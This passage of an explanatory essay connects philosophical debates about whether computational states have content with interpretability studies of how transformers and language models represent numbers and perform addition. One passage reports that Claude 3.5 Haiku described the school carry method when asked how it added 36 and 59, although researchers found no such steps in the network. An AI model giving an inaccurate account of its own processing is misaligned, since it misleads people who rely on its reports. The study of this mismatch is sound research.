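This argument assumes that a change of content can count as a test even if the vehicle changes with it. Someone who accepts the formality argument will want to change only the content and keep the vehicle fixed, in which case the person's behaviour should stay the same. Rescorla could answer that this demand is too strict. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas while every molecule keeps moving exactly as before, yet we do not conclude that temperature has no effect on pressure.

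But the molecules determine the temperature, whereas a thought's vehicle may not determine what the thought is about. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, another planet has a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical composition. A thirsty person there wants that liquid, not water. If she is otherwise a duplicate of someone on Earth, she will walk to the sink in the same way. Rescorla says his paper answers objections based on Twin Earth, and he claims only that at least some changes of content affect what a person does.

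Some changes of reference affect the adder too. If an engineer turns on the right-hand switch of register 1, the register will refer to three instead of two, and the adder's answer will change from five to six. To reach his conclusion about computers, Rescorla has to give more weight to the case where users change their convention and leave the switches alone. He then needs a reason not to give the same weight to Twin Earth. His reason is that a computer's users can reassign its contents at will, while a person's contents are too closely tied to how she thinks for anyone to reassign them. That is plausible, but it means his reply defends content in minds and not in registers.

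Carrie Figdor also defends the causal role of content. She argues that a computational view of the mind allows content that depends on a thinker's surroundings to have effects. She opens by calling the opposite view "a truth universally acknowledged", a phrase borrowed from Jane Austen.

### Theory and gloss

Noam Chomsky treats content as only a label. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), reports that for Chomsky, a scientist who calls a state a "representation of an edge" is only sorting states by their role in processing, and need not suppose that the state has any relation to edges. Chomsky's view removes the upper span from Cummins's picture of Tower Bridge, where that span stands for the function on numbers and the lower span for the machine's state changes. "Register 1 refers to two" would then mean only that register 1 is in a state of the type labelled "two", much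 as a shirt number labels a footballer.

Egan objects that intelligent systems have many kinds of internal states, and on this view too many of them would count as representations. She also thinks scientists need some notion of representing *something* to connect their theories with the abilities they set out to explain, such as the ability to see where things are.

Egan's own view divides content in two. One of her examples is Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching. On this theory, to pick up a cup, the brain works out where the hand is, partly from the angles of the joints, subtracts the hand's position from the cup's, and turns the difference into changes in the joint angles. The middle step is vector subtraction. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of some fixed point and 20 in front of it, and the cup is 30 to the right and 50 in front, the hand has to move 20 centimetres to the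 right and 30 forward. Egan notes that a sailor who knows where her ship and some buried treasure are relative to her home port can find her course by the same subtraction.

The inputs to this step represent two vectors, and the output represents their difference. Egan calls this *mathematical content* and regards it as essential to the theory because it identifies the kind of device the theory is about. Describing the vectors as the positions of a hand and a cup gives their *cognitive content*, which she places in an *intentional gloss* on the theory. The theory itself covers the vehicles, the operations on them, the mathematical function and the algorithm. It also includes general facts about the environment that explain why computing this function is useful there.

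Egan regards cognitive content as a gloss because theorists choose it partly for convenience. A state in a frog's visual system makes the frog snap at flies, but it also responds to other small dark moving things, and no causal relation singles out one of these as the content. She also imagines identical visual mechanisms on two planets. On Earth the mechanism tracks edges, but on the other planet, where light behaves differently, it tracks shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would then need an appendix to find out how they see edges.

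When register 1 belongs to an adding circuit, "register 1 refers to two" gives it a mathematical content, so Egan would include the claim in the theory proper. If the same register controls a change machine, "register 1 refers to two coins" is part of the gloss.

Some critics think she is wrong to put the number before the quantity it measures. Suppose the visual system estimates that an object is 5 metres away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the number five depends on our choice of unit, since the same estimate is 500 in centimetres. On this view, the depth matters for explaining perception, not the number. The objection does not affect a plain adder, whose numbers have no units, but it does affect the change machine. If each coin is worth ten cents, we could say that 010 refers to two, counting coins, or to twenty, counting cents, and the machine would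 pay out the same coins.

Egan also says that a theory in cognitive science does not depend on finding a natural relation, such as causation, that gives a state its mathematical content. This makes it hard to see how she would choose between the usual reading of the adder and the one with the labels swapped, since the circuit computes a well-defined function under either.

### One gate, two functions

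Shagrir argues in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) that content helps determine which computation a system performs. If he is right, content cannot be just a gloss on a computation that theorists have identified without it.

His example is a small electronic device with two gates, which receive and emit between 0 and 10 volts. Anything below 5 volts counts as 0, and anything above it counts as 1. The first gate gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The second gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, so it computes XOR. If the same two digits go to both gates, the device adds them. For example, if the digits are 1 and 1, the gates produce 1 and 0, which form 10, the binary numeral for two.

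Shagrir then supposes that the gates turn out to distinguish three ranges of voltage: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). The first gate produces these outputs:

| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | low | middle | middle |
| First input middle | middle | middle | middle |
| First input high | middle | middle | high |

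If we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts, so that low and middle count as 0 and only high counts as 1, this is still an AND gate. If we instead draw the line at 2.5 volts, middle and high both count as 1. The same gate then outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The second gate also becomes an OR gate, so the device no longer adds. When both inputs are high, the gates emit high and middle. This output is 10, the binary numeral for two, with the line at 5 volts, but 11 with the line at 2.5 volts.

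Shagrir uses this example in a general argument. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once, but when scientists describe what it computes, they count only the structure that underlies the task they are studying. Suppose that Mary and Paul both have a visual module that computes depth, and one of Mary's neurons has a third voltage range. A theory of vision would still give the two modules the same computational description. The physics of the module cannot determine which structure to count, because all of them are present in it, so Shagrir argues that content determines this. If a neuron fires below 5 millivolts whenever someone sees something green and above 5 whenever she sees something red, then the boundary between the two voltage ranges belongs at 5.

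He thinks content matters only through which of the things represented belong together and other mathematical relations among them. If the same neuron separated round objects from rectangular ones, the line would still be at 5 millivolts and the computation would be the same.

One could object that the device computes a single function of three values, the one in the table, and that AND and OR describe it incompletely. Shagrir replies that two devices used for addition count as computing the same thing even if only one has a middle range. He adds that a device could implement one structure in its voltages and another in the temperature of its gates, and that there may be no deeper structure that combines them.

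The step to content is less secure. Shagrir reaches it by elimination. He argues that neither the system's internal physics nor its sensors can select the structure, which leaves features of the environment and conscious experience, and he associates both with content. But something outside a gate can give us a reason to draw the line between voltages in one place even if the voltages represent nothing. Suppose the first gate's output goes to a lamp that lights only above 5 volts. The lamp responds differently to high and middle, so an engineer has a reason to call the gate an AND gate. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) discusses an objection he calls "externalism without content". His 2001 paper says that connecting extra devices does not always help, because the enlarged system can also have more than one structure.

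The example also bears on the formality argument, which holds that content is causally irrelevant because computation is insensitive to it. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) accept the premise for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. They argue that content can still be causally relevant because one physical state can belong to several formal structures, as the middle voltage does.

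### The dispute over Egan's book

Shagrir returned to the subject in an online symposium on Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). His example is a simpler gate with only two voltage ranges, whose output is high if either input is high. The gate controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage. The gate's output is low only if both inputs are low, so the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. Shagrir says we would explain the first arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes AND. Since the gate is the same in both arrangements, something outside it must make the difference, and he thinks the difference is in what the voltages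 represent.

Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. The sensors send different voltages in the two arrangements, and the gate's internal organization determines how it responds. These facts may support a description in terms of pressure, but that description does not explain what the arm does. Egan says that once a theorist has specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, no fact about its computation remains for content to determine.

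This is a good answer to why the arm moves. Someone who knew the wiring and the voltages could predict every movement without thinking of the voltages as representing pressure. It is less clear that Egan can now keep mathematical content in the theory proper. If the causal facts are enough to explain the movement, a theorist could leave out OR and AND as well. Shagrir warns that if computational theories do not distinguish between OR and AND, mathematical content is as much a gloss as cognitive content. Egan could reply that naming the function lets theorists use what they already know about it. But this is a reason of convenience, much like her reasons for adding a gloss.

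Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, also in the symposium, base their objection on how neuroscientists work. To identify a vehicle, experimenters look for a neural signal that varies with something they can control or measure, such as a feature of an image. They provisionally take this to be what the signal represents, then revise their ideas about the vehicle, its content and its function together. Mace and Roskies argue that if neuroscientists depend on content to find the vehicles, content belongs in the theory.

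In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan separates the feature of the image from the content. The feature and its causal relation to the neural signal belong in the theory proper. Both help determine the content, but so do the theorist's interests. She accepts that a provisional content can serve as a placeholder in an unfinished theory. Researchers may start by saying that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what the cells respond to, and then correct the description.

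Egan is right that we can find something by a property that is not essential to it, as a prospector can find gold by its colour. But her reply depends on having a finished theory that does not need the provisional content. Where researchers have not yet found the structures and processes, "these cells represent edges" may be the best explanation they have.

### What a list of gates leaves out

A description that omits content can also leave out too much. Like the archaeologist with her adding machine, an engineer with a complete list of a circuit's gates might not see that the circuit adds. Dietrich argues more generally that to explain which function a machine computes, we have to interpret its first state as the function's input and its last state as the output.

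He illustrates this with an unfamiliar calculator. If someone enters 2 + 2, it does nothing except repeat the last 2, but if she enters 2 2 +, it shows 4. When she enters 1 2 3 4 +, it shows 7, and when she enters 1 2 + 3 + 4 +, it shows 10. She guesses that the calculator keeps its numbers in a *stack*, a pile in which each new item goes on top. The plus key removes the top two numbers and puts their sum back:

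```
enter 1, 2     stack: 2 1
press +        stack: 3
enter 3        stack: 3 3
press +        stack: 6
enter 4        stack: 4 6
press +        stack: 10
```

This explains why the plus has to come last and why 1 2 3 4 + gives 7, since the plus adds only the top two numbers, 4 and 3. The stack is a mechanism, but the investigator found it by treating the displays as numbers. Someone who saw only shapes would have had no reason to connect "7" with "3" and "4". Egan could accept all of this, since the contents here are mathematical.

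Dietrich finds a more general version of the claim in a 1982 paper by Brian Cantwell Smith. According to Smith, a calculator differs from a steam plant or a food processor in that its behaviour is best explained in terms of what its signs mean.

Errors provide a further argument. Dietrich imagines a telephone receiver that produces the sound of "goodbye" whenever it receives the signal for "hello". The relation between the current and the sound could be perfectly regular, and a physicist could describe it completely, but we can recognize the error only if we interpret the current and the sound as words. Similarly, we could not tell that 001 is a wrong answer from an accurate list of the gates in the adder with the cut carry line.

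However, a standard of correctness does not have to mention content. *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an online philosophy conference paper, draws on Piccinini's theory that a digital computer takes in strings of digits and produces strings of digits. It argues that this theory easily accounts for miscomputation, even if nothing outside the system affects its computational structure. An inspector with a list of the correct strings could reject the damaged adder without knowing what any string meant. But whoever wrote the list had to decide that 101 belongs on it and 001 does not. To explain that decision, she would have to say that the circuit is supposed to add and that the strings stand for two, three and five.

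A machine's output can also be wrong about the world when its arithmetic is right. Egan gives the example of an Ames room, a distorted room in which people misjudge the shape of the space around them. The visual system computes the same mathematical function as usual, but here the function does not help people see what is there. Similarly, if a child slips under the bar of a turnstile, the register may refer to two when three people have gone in, even though every logic gate has worked properly. To explain the error, we have to say that the register was supposed to count people.

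Dietrich also tries to show that machines respond to reference. In the programming language Lisp, `(+ x 1)` adds one to the value of `x`. If `x` has the value `6`, the machine must look up that value to produce `7`. Dietrich concludes that the machine itself treats `x` as standing for `6`, so computers do not manipulate symbols purely by their form. If a programmer changes the value of `x` to `7`, the result changes to `8`, so what `x` stands for affects the computation. But as Dietrich acknowledges, `x` here stands for another expression in the machine, not for the number six. Fodor could say that looking up `x` is another formal operation, in which one symbol leads the machine to another.

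### Ramsey's test

One can also ask whether a state should count as a representation at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that a theorist who calls a state a representation should be able to explain how it serves as one in the system, and not only what causes it and what it causes. He calls this the *job description challenge*. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, for example, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the pull of the trigger tells us nothing more about the gun. Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations are like the firing pin, because the only evidence for calling them representations is that they respond reliably to something.

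He thinks some states in traditional computational theories pass. A state can pass by being part of a model or map that the system uses to solve a problem about whatever the map depicts. It can also pass by being an input or output of a part whose task we have to describe in terms of what its inputs and outputs represent. For example, a machine might multiply three by two by adding three to zero and then adding three again. To explain how it multiplies, we have to say that one part of it adds, so that part's inputs and outputs have to stand for numbers.

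Suppose a theatre's turnstile is wired to a bell that rings whenever someone comes in. Saying that the pulse in the wire represents a visitor explains no more than saying that the pulse rings the bell. Now suppose the turnstile advances a register instead, and a circuit subtracts the number in the register from the number of seats. Visitors no longer affect the mechanism once they have passed the turnstile, but the circuit can still calculate how many seats are free because the register keeps a count of the visitors. Saying that the register refers to the number of visitors helps here because it explains why the subtraction gives the number of free seats.

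A state can pass Ramsey's test even if the formality argument is correct, because the test does not require reference to cause anything. For example, the theatre's doors may lock when the house is full because certain switches are on. But a state does not pass just because it reliably appears whenever there are two of something. The rest of the system also has to use the state as a number, such as by adding to it or subtracting it from something else.

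## How neural networks represent numbers and add them

The theatre's register refers to the number of visitors because a circuit subtracts the register's value from the number of seats. Similarly, researchers look in trained networks for an activation that varies with a number and that later parts of the network use as that number. When they find one, they still have to work out how the network encodes the number and how it adds, because nobody chose its encoding or its algorithm.

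Most of this research concerns *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or whole numbers, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The lists then go through a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another's, and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, transforms the information at each position using simple units called neurons. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use earlier results. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the last position to score every token that could come next. After "7+5=", the highest score should go to "12".

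The list at one position is the nearest thing a transformer has to a register. In GPT-J, a language model with six billion adjustable settings, this list has 4,096 entries. A number may be spread over many entries, which may also hold other information.

### Addition as rotation

The clearest results come from small networks that do only one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that sums start again from zero after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

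They found that the network places numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, the number *a* becomes the point

```
(cos wa, sin wa)
```

A circle with a period of 10 is a simpler example than one with a period of 113. Each step is 36 degrees, so seven is at 252 degrees and five is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. The position at 72 degrees represents two, the last digit of twelve. The circle works like one of the dials in a residue notation, except that its position is a pair of coordinates.

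Because the embedding contains coordinates and not angles, the network cannot simply add 252 to 180. It can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying the coordinates of the inputs:

```
cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
```

Seven is at (−0.31, −0.95) and five is at (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.31, 0.95), which is the point at 72 degrees.

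To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. In the example, two gets a score of 1, and its neighbours one and three get 0.81. With 113 numbers evenly spaced around one circle in their usual order, the neighbours would get more than 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer.

The network avoids this by using five circles at once. Each circle contains all 113 numbers, in a different order. Going up by one moves the point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places, depending on the circle. If we give the circles equal weight and add their scores, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

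Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas, each containing only sines and cosines of a single frequency. The network's error rose by 3%, but its accuracy did not change. It performed much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and became more accurate when they removed everything else. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), whose authors include Nanda and Chan, replicated the result for addition modulo 113.

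For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others. The circular mechanism developed over the next 8,000 passes, and accuracy on unseen sums then rose to nearly 100% as training removed the memorized answers. The mechanism behind the answers had completely changed, but anyone who looked only at the training sums could have given the same content description before and after: the network takes two numbers and produces their sum.

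### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can represent numbers on circles and add them correctly without using these multiplications. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the *Clock*. The other had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. It also placed its numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it used a different method, called the *Pizza*.

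The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. On the circle with period 10, the point halfway between seven and five is (−0.65, −0.48), which is at an angle of 216 degrees and 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. In general, the midpoint is

```
cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))
```

The second factor gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. Doubling 216 degrees gives 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, the position of two. The pair one and one has its midpoint at 36 degrees, directly opposite 216, and doubling 36 also gives 72. All the pairs whose sum ends in two have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to or, in the researchers' image, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

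The Clock has to multiply one input by another, but the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. It can use absolute values to double an angle because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An MLP can easily compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated circuits in their trained networks.

The first factor in the midpoint formula, which depends on *a* − *b*, has no counterpart in the Clock. The two methods give a candidate *c* these scores:

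```
Clock:   cos w(a + b − c)
Pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)
```

For example, 1 + 1, 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 all end in two. On the circle with period 10, the Clock gives the answer two a score of 1 in all three cases, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31. The Pizza fails completely when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. Seven and two have their midpoint at the centre, as do six and one, so the Pizza cannot use this circle to distinguish a sum of nine from a sum of seven.

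Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They grouped each network's scores for the correct answers by *a* − *b*, then divided the typical spread within a group by the spread over all sums. A low value means that *a* − *b* accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

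They also measured how similarly the scores change when the first number's point moves slightly and when the second's does. The changes should be the same if the network averages the points. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other one is. The similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

The researchers then reduced each network to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for some values of *a* − *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91% of sums right and the Clock network got 100%. As with the cut carry line and the stuck dial, damage that does not change the contents of the inputs can reveal the algorithm.

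The statements "this activation refers to seven" and "the output refers to the sum modulo 59" are true of both intact networks. A more detailed description of what their states refer to could distinguish the networks by including the quantity that depends on *a* − *b*. But nobody would have had a reason to include that quantity before finding out that one of the networks averages its inputs.

The networks' architecture helped determine which method they learned. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs and found a fairly sharp boundary, above which the networks tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was about a tenth or less. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated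 curves.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions how different the two methods are, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a dial with three positions and a dial with five can together represent every number from 0 to 14. Because 59 is prime, it doesn't divide into equal groups, but a neuron can still respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals. In one Pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to some number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it.

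Both papers can be right. Two machines can run the same program for Euclid's method even if they compute the remainders differently. Likewise, the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm if "combine the positions on this circle" counts as a basic operation, but two if the basic operations are multiplying and averaging.

### Digits and helices in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, so researchers cannot expect its mechanism to be as tidy. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined the errors that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model of this kind is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 834. If it handled each number as a single quantity,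 with some noise, its errors should usually be small.

The pattern suggested that the model represents each decimal digit separately. To test this, Levy and Geva trained *probes*, small models that predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Each probe predicted one digit as a position on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on another 200. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. For most other bases the figure was no more than about 20%, and a probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. The base 10 result is surprising for Llama, which receives every number up to 999 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

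Levy and Geva then used the circles to change a number during a run. Moving the tens digit of 375 halfway round its circle should turn the 7 into a 2 and make the number 325. For prompts such as "375+0=", Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. This is far better than the 0.1% expected from inserting a random number, so the digit circles affect the output. But the change usually missed its exact target, so the model may also represent the same number elsewhere, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

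Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a similar but not identical notation. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by nine quantities:

```
a
cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

The first quantity increases steadily with the number, and the others go round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A steady increase combined with a single circle makes a *helix*, like a spiral staircase, but Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the increase and all four circles together. For example, twelve is at the starting point of the circle with period 2, two-fifths of the way round the one with period 5, one-fifth of the way round the one with period 10, and twelve hundredths of the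 way round the one with period 100.

The circle with period 10 gives the units digit, as in Levy and Geva's account. The accounts differ over the tens. If the tens digit has its own circle, the numbers from 20 to 29 all share one point, and the point jumps a tenth of a turn between 29 and 30. On a circle with period 100, the point instead moves 3.6 degrees with each number. The digit probes cannot easily show which account is right, because suitably rounding the position on the period-100 circle would also give the correct tens digit. Two research teams can therefore agree that a state refers to 29 and still disagree about its notation.

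The smaller circles add precision. The circle with period 100 is enough in principle to distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are close together on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so knowing that an answer is even rules out both of its neighbours. Levy and Geva suggest that representing a number by its digits has a similar advantage. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 if the network represents the number as one quantity, but isn't enough to change any digit if it represents each one separately.

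To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, replaced its state for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. In GPT-J, inserting the real state for the new number raised the score by 8.34, inserting the helix alone raised it by 7.21, and inserting a curve with powers of *a* in place of circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so GPT-J may use further structure for those.

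Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into a score for each possible answer. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they could not isolate the calculation by which the MLPs get from the helices for *a* and *b* to the helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step. They themselves mention the Pizza as a reason for caution, and they found weaker evidence for the sum's helix in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. For GPT-J, they have a good account of the contents, much of the notation, and the order of the main steps, but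 not of the central operation.

### One algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues doubt that language models have a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, they found a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the middle and late layers, they needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

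Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and many wrong ones. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both, and a few more neurons could raise 158 above the other two.

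Nikankin and colleagues call such rules *heuristics* and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". They automatically assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with the prompts expected to activate neurons of that type. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons in Llama3-8B fell into at least one type. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

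On this account, very little in the network refers to 158. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 represents a range, and other neurons represent facts about one of the inputs. A probe could read the exact answer from the whole activation at the last position, but only from the middle of the network onwards. That activation may refer to 158 even though each of the many neurons that produced it represents something less specific.

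This study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's both examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both find that a small proportion of neurons in the later MLPs performs most of the computation. They disagree mainly over how to describe those neurons as a group. A neuron that responds to odd sums could be following a heuristic about odd numbers, or it could be part of the circle with period 2. To call the whole an algorithm, one would have to show that the neurons fit together according to a plan. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter, but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism.

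### 36 + 59, and counting to the end of a line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total at about 92. Another computes the last digit of the sum, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Later parts of the network combine the two results into 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cautiously describes this work as an attempt to recover the procedure of one specific model.

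When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had found no such steps in the network. The model had learned from text how people explain addition, and it had separately learned to add. Its description is right about the contents of the computation, the numbers 36, 59 and 95, but wrong about the algorithm. Checking the answer would not reveal this error, because both methods give 95.

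Numbers also matter in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although tokens vary in length and the text doesn't include the count. The researchers found that the model's activations represent the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A second curve represents the line width. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when the count is close to the width. The model can then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

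This count plays much the same role as the theatre's register. The model uses it to compute how much room is left, so saying that the activation refers to the number of characters helps explain why the line breaks where it does. But someone who knew only the number would not have guessed that the model makes the comparison by rotating curves.

### Adding months as numbers

A representation that seems well suited to a calculation may play no part in it. Language models represent months as points on a circle, with December next to January. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

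Their evidence comes from moving part of an activation from one run to another. When they moved the relevant part from a run on "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114 instead, perhaps because sums of months never reach the hundreds. If answers like 114 are counted, the transfer from months to addition produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time. It never produced a month.

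Here a claim about reference changes what we should expect. If the transferred activation referred to a month, sums of 9 and 21 should have the same effect, because both lead to September. They led to different numbers, so the activation at that stage refers to the total before it is converted to a month. This also explains some of the model's errors. When asked which month is twenty months after October, it can work out 30 correctly and then fail to convert it to the right month. For the month questions the model got wrong, 63% of the transfers showed that it had found the correct sum.

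Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the MLP's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activation in a fixed direction on its group's circle, by an amount that depends on the inputs. Together, the pushes in a group point to the position of the sum.

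This fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. It is also evidence against describing these neurons as an unordered collection, since the neurons in a group depend on one another to point in the right direction. The architecture may help too, because each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to be added. In ordinary addition, all of them mix the two inputs.

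### Findings from 2026

Later work supports the finding that language models use periods suited to base 10. Feucht and colleagues found such periods in Llama-3.1-8B even for weekdays and hours, where periods of 7 and 24 might seem more natural. They also cite *Convergent Evolution* (2026), on how different language models learn similar representations of numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports earlier evidence from Zhu and colleagues that models also use a simpler representation, a line along which they encode the logarithm of a whole number. Such a line could supply a rough size, like the one in the 36 + 59 case, while the circles supply the exact digits.

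The evidence for particular algorithms is more limited. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and warn that others may use a different mechanism. They did not find out how the model converts 14 into February. To set the sum directly by moving the activation to chosen points on the circles, they had to make the change ten times as strong as the model's own signal. The models in these studies are also small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026, so the results do not show how newer models add.

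Researchers still dispute whether any of these models has learned a general rule for addition. The most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which takes its name from Kripke's argument about plus and quus. The paper used a probe to look for the remainders of the inputs and of the sum in a model's activations. Training improved the model's representation of these remainders, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those it had trained on.

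According to the paper, a longer sum tests both whether the model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the addition procedure to them, and the model could have failed at either. Still, the result shows that a network can have better states for numbers without having a procedure that extends to longer numbers. The column rule, by contrast, works for a register of any length.

The studies establish different things about content, notation, algorithm and architecture:

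| Study | Content | Notation | Algorithm | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Two inputs and their sum modulo 113 | Points on five circles | Multiplies coordinates to add angles | One layer; attention and MLP do the multiplication |
| Zhong and colleagues | Two inputs and their sum modulo 59 | Circles in the main cases; many other networks use something else | Clock or Pizza, depending on the network | Stronger attention favours the Clock |
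| Levy and Geva | The digits of a number | Base 10, with a circle for each digit | Outside the scope of the study | Same notation whether tokens are digits or longer numbers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Two inputs and their sum | A line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Main steps clear in GPT-J; central operation unknown | Attention heads move the numbers; MLPs add them |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Ranges and patterns in inputs and answers | No single notation for whole numbers | Many separate heuristics | A few neurons in the middle and late MLPs |
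| Lindsey and colleagues | Rough size and last digit of a sum | Separate states for size and last digit | Two parallel paths that combine | Different components for each path |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Characters so far and width of the line | Positions along curves | Compares the curves by rotating one | Attention heads do the comparison |
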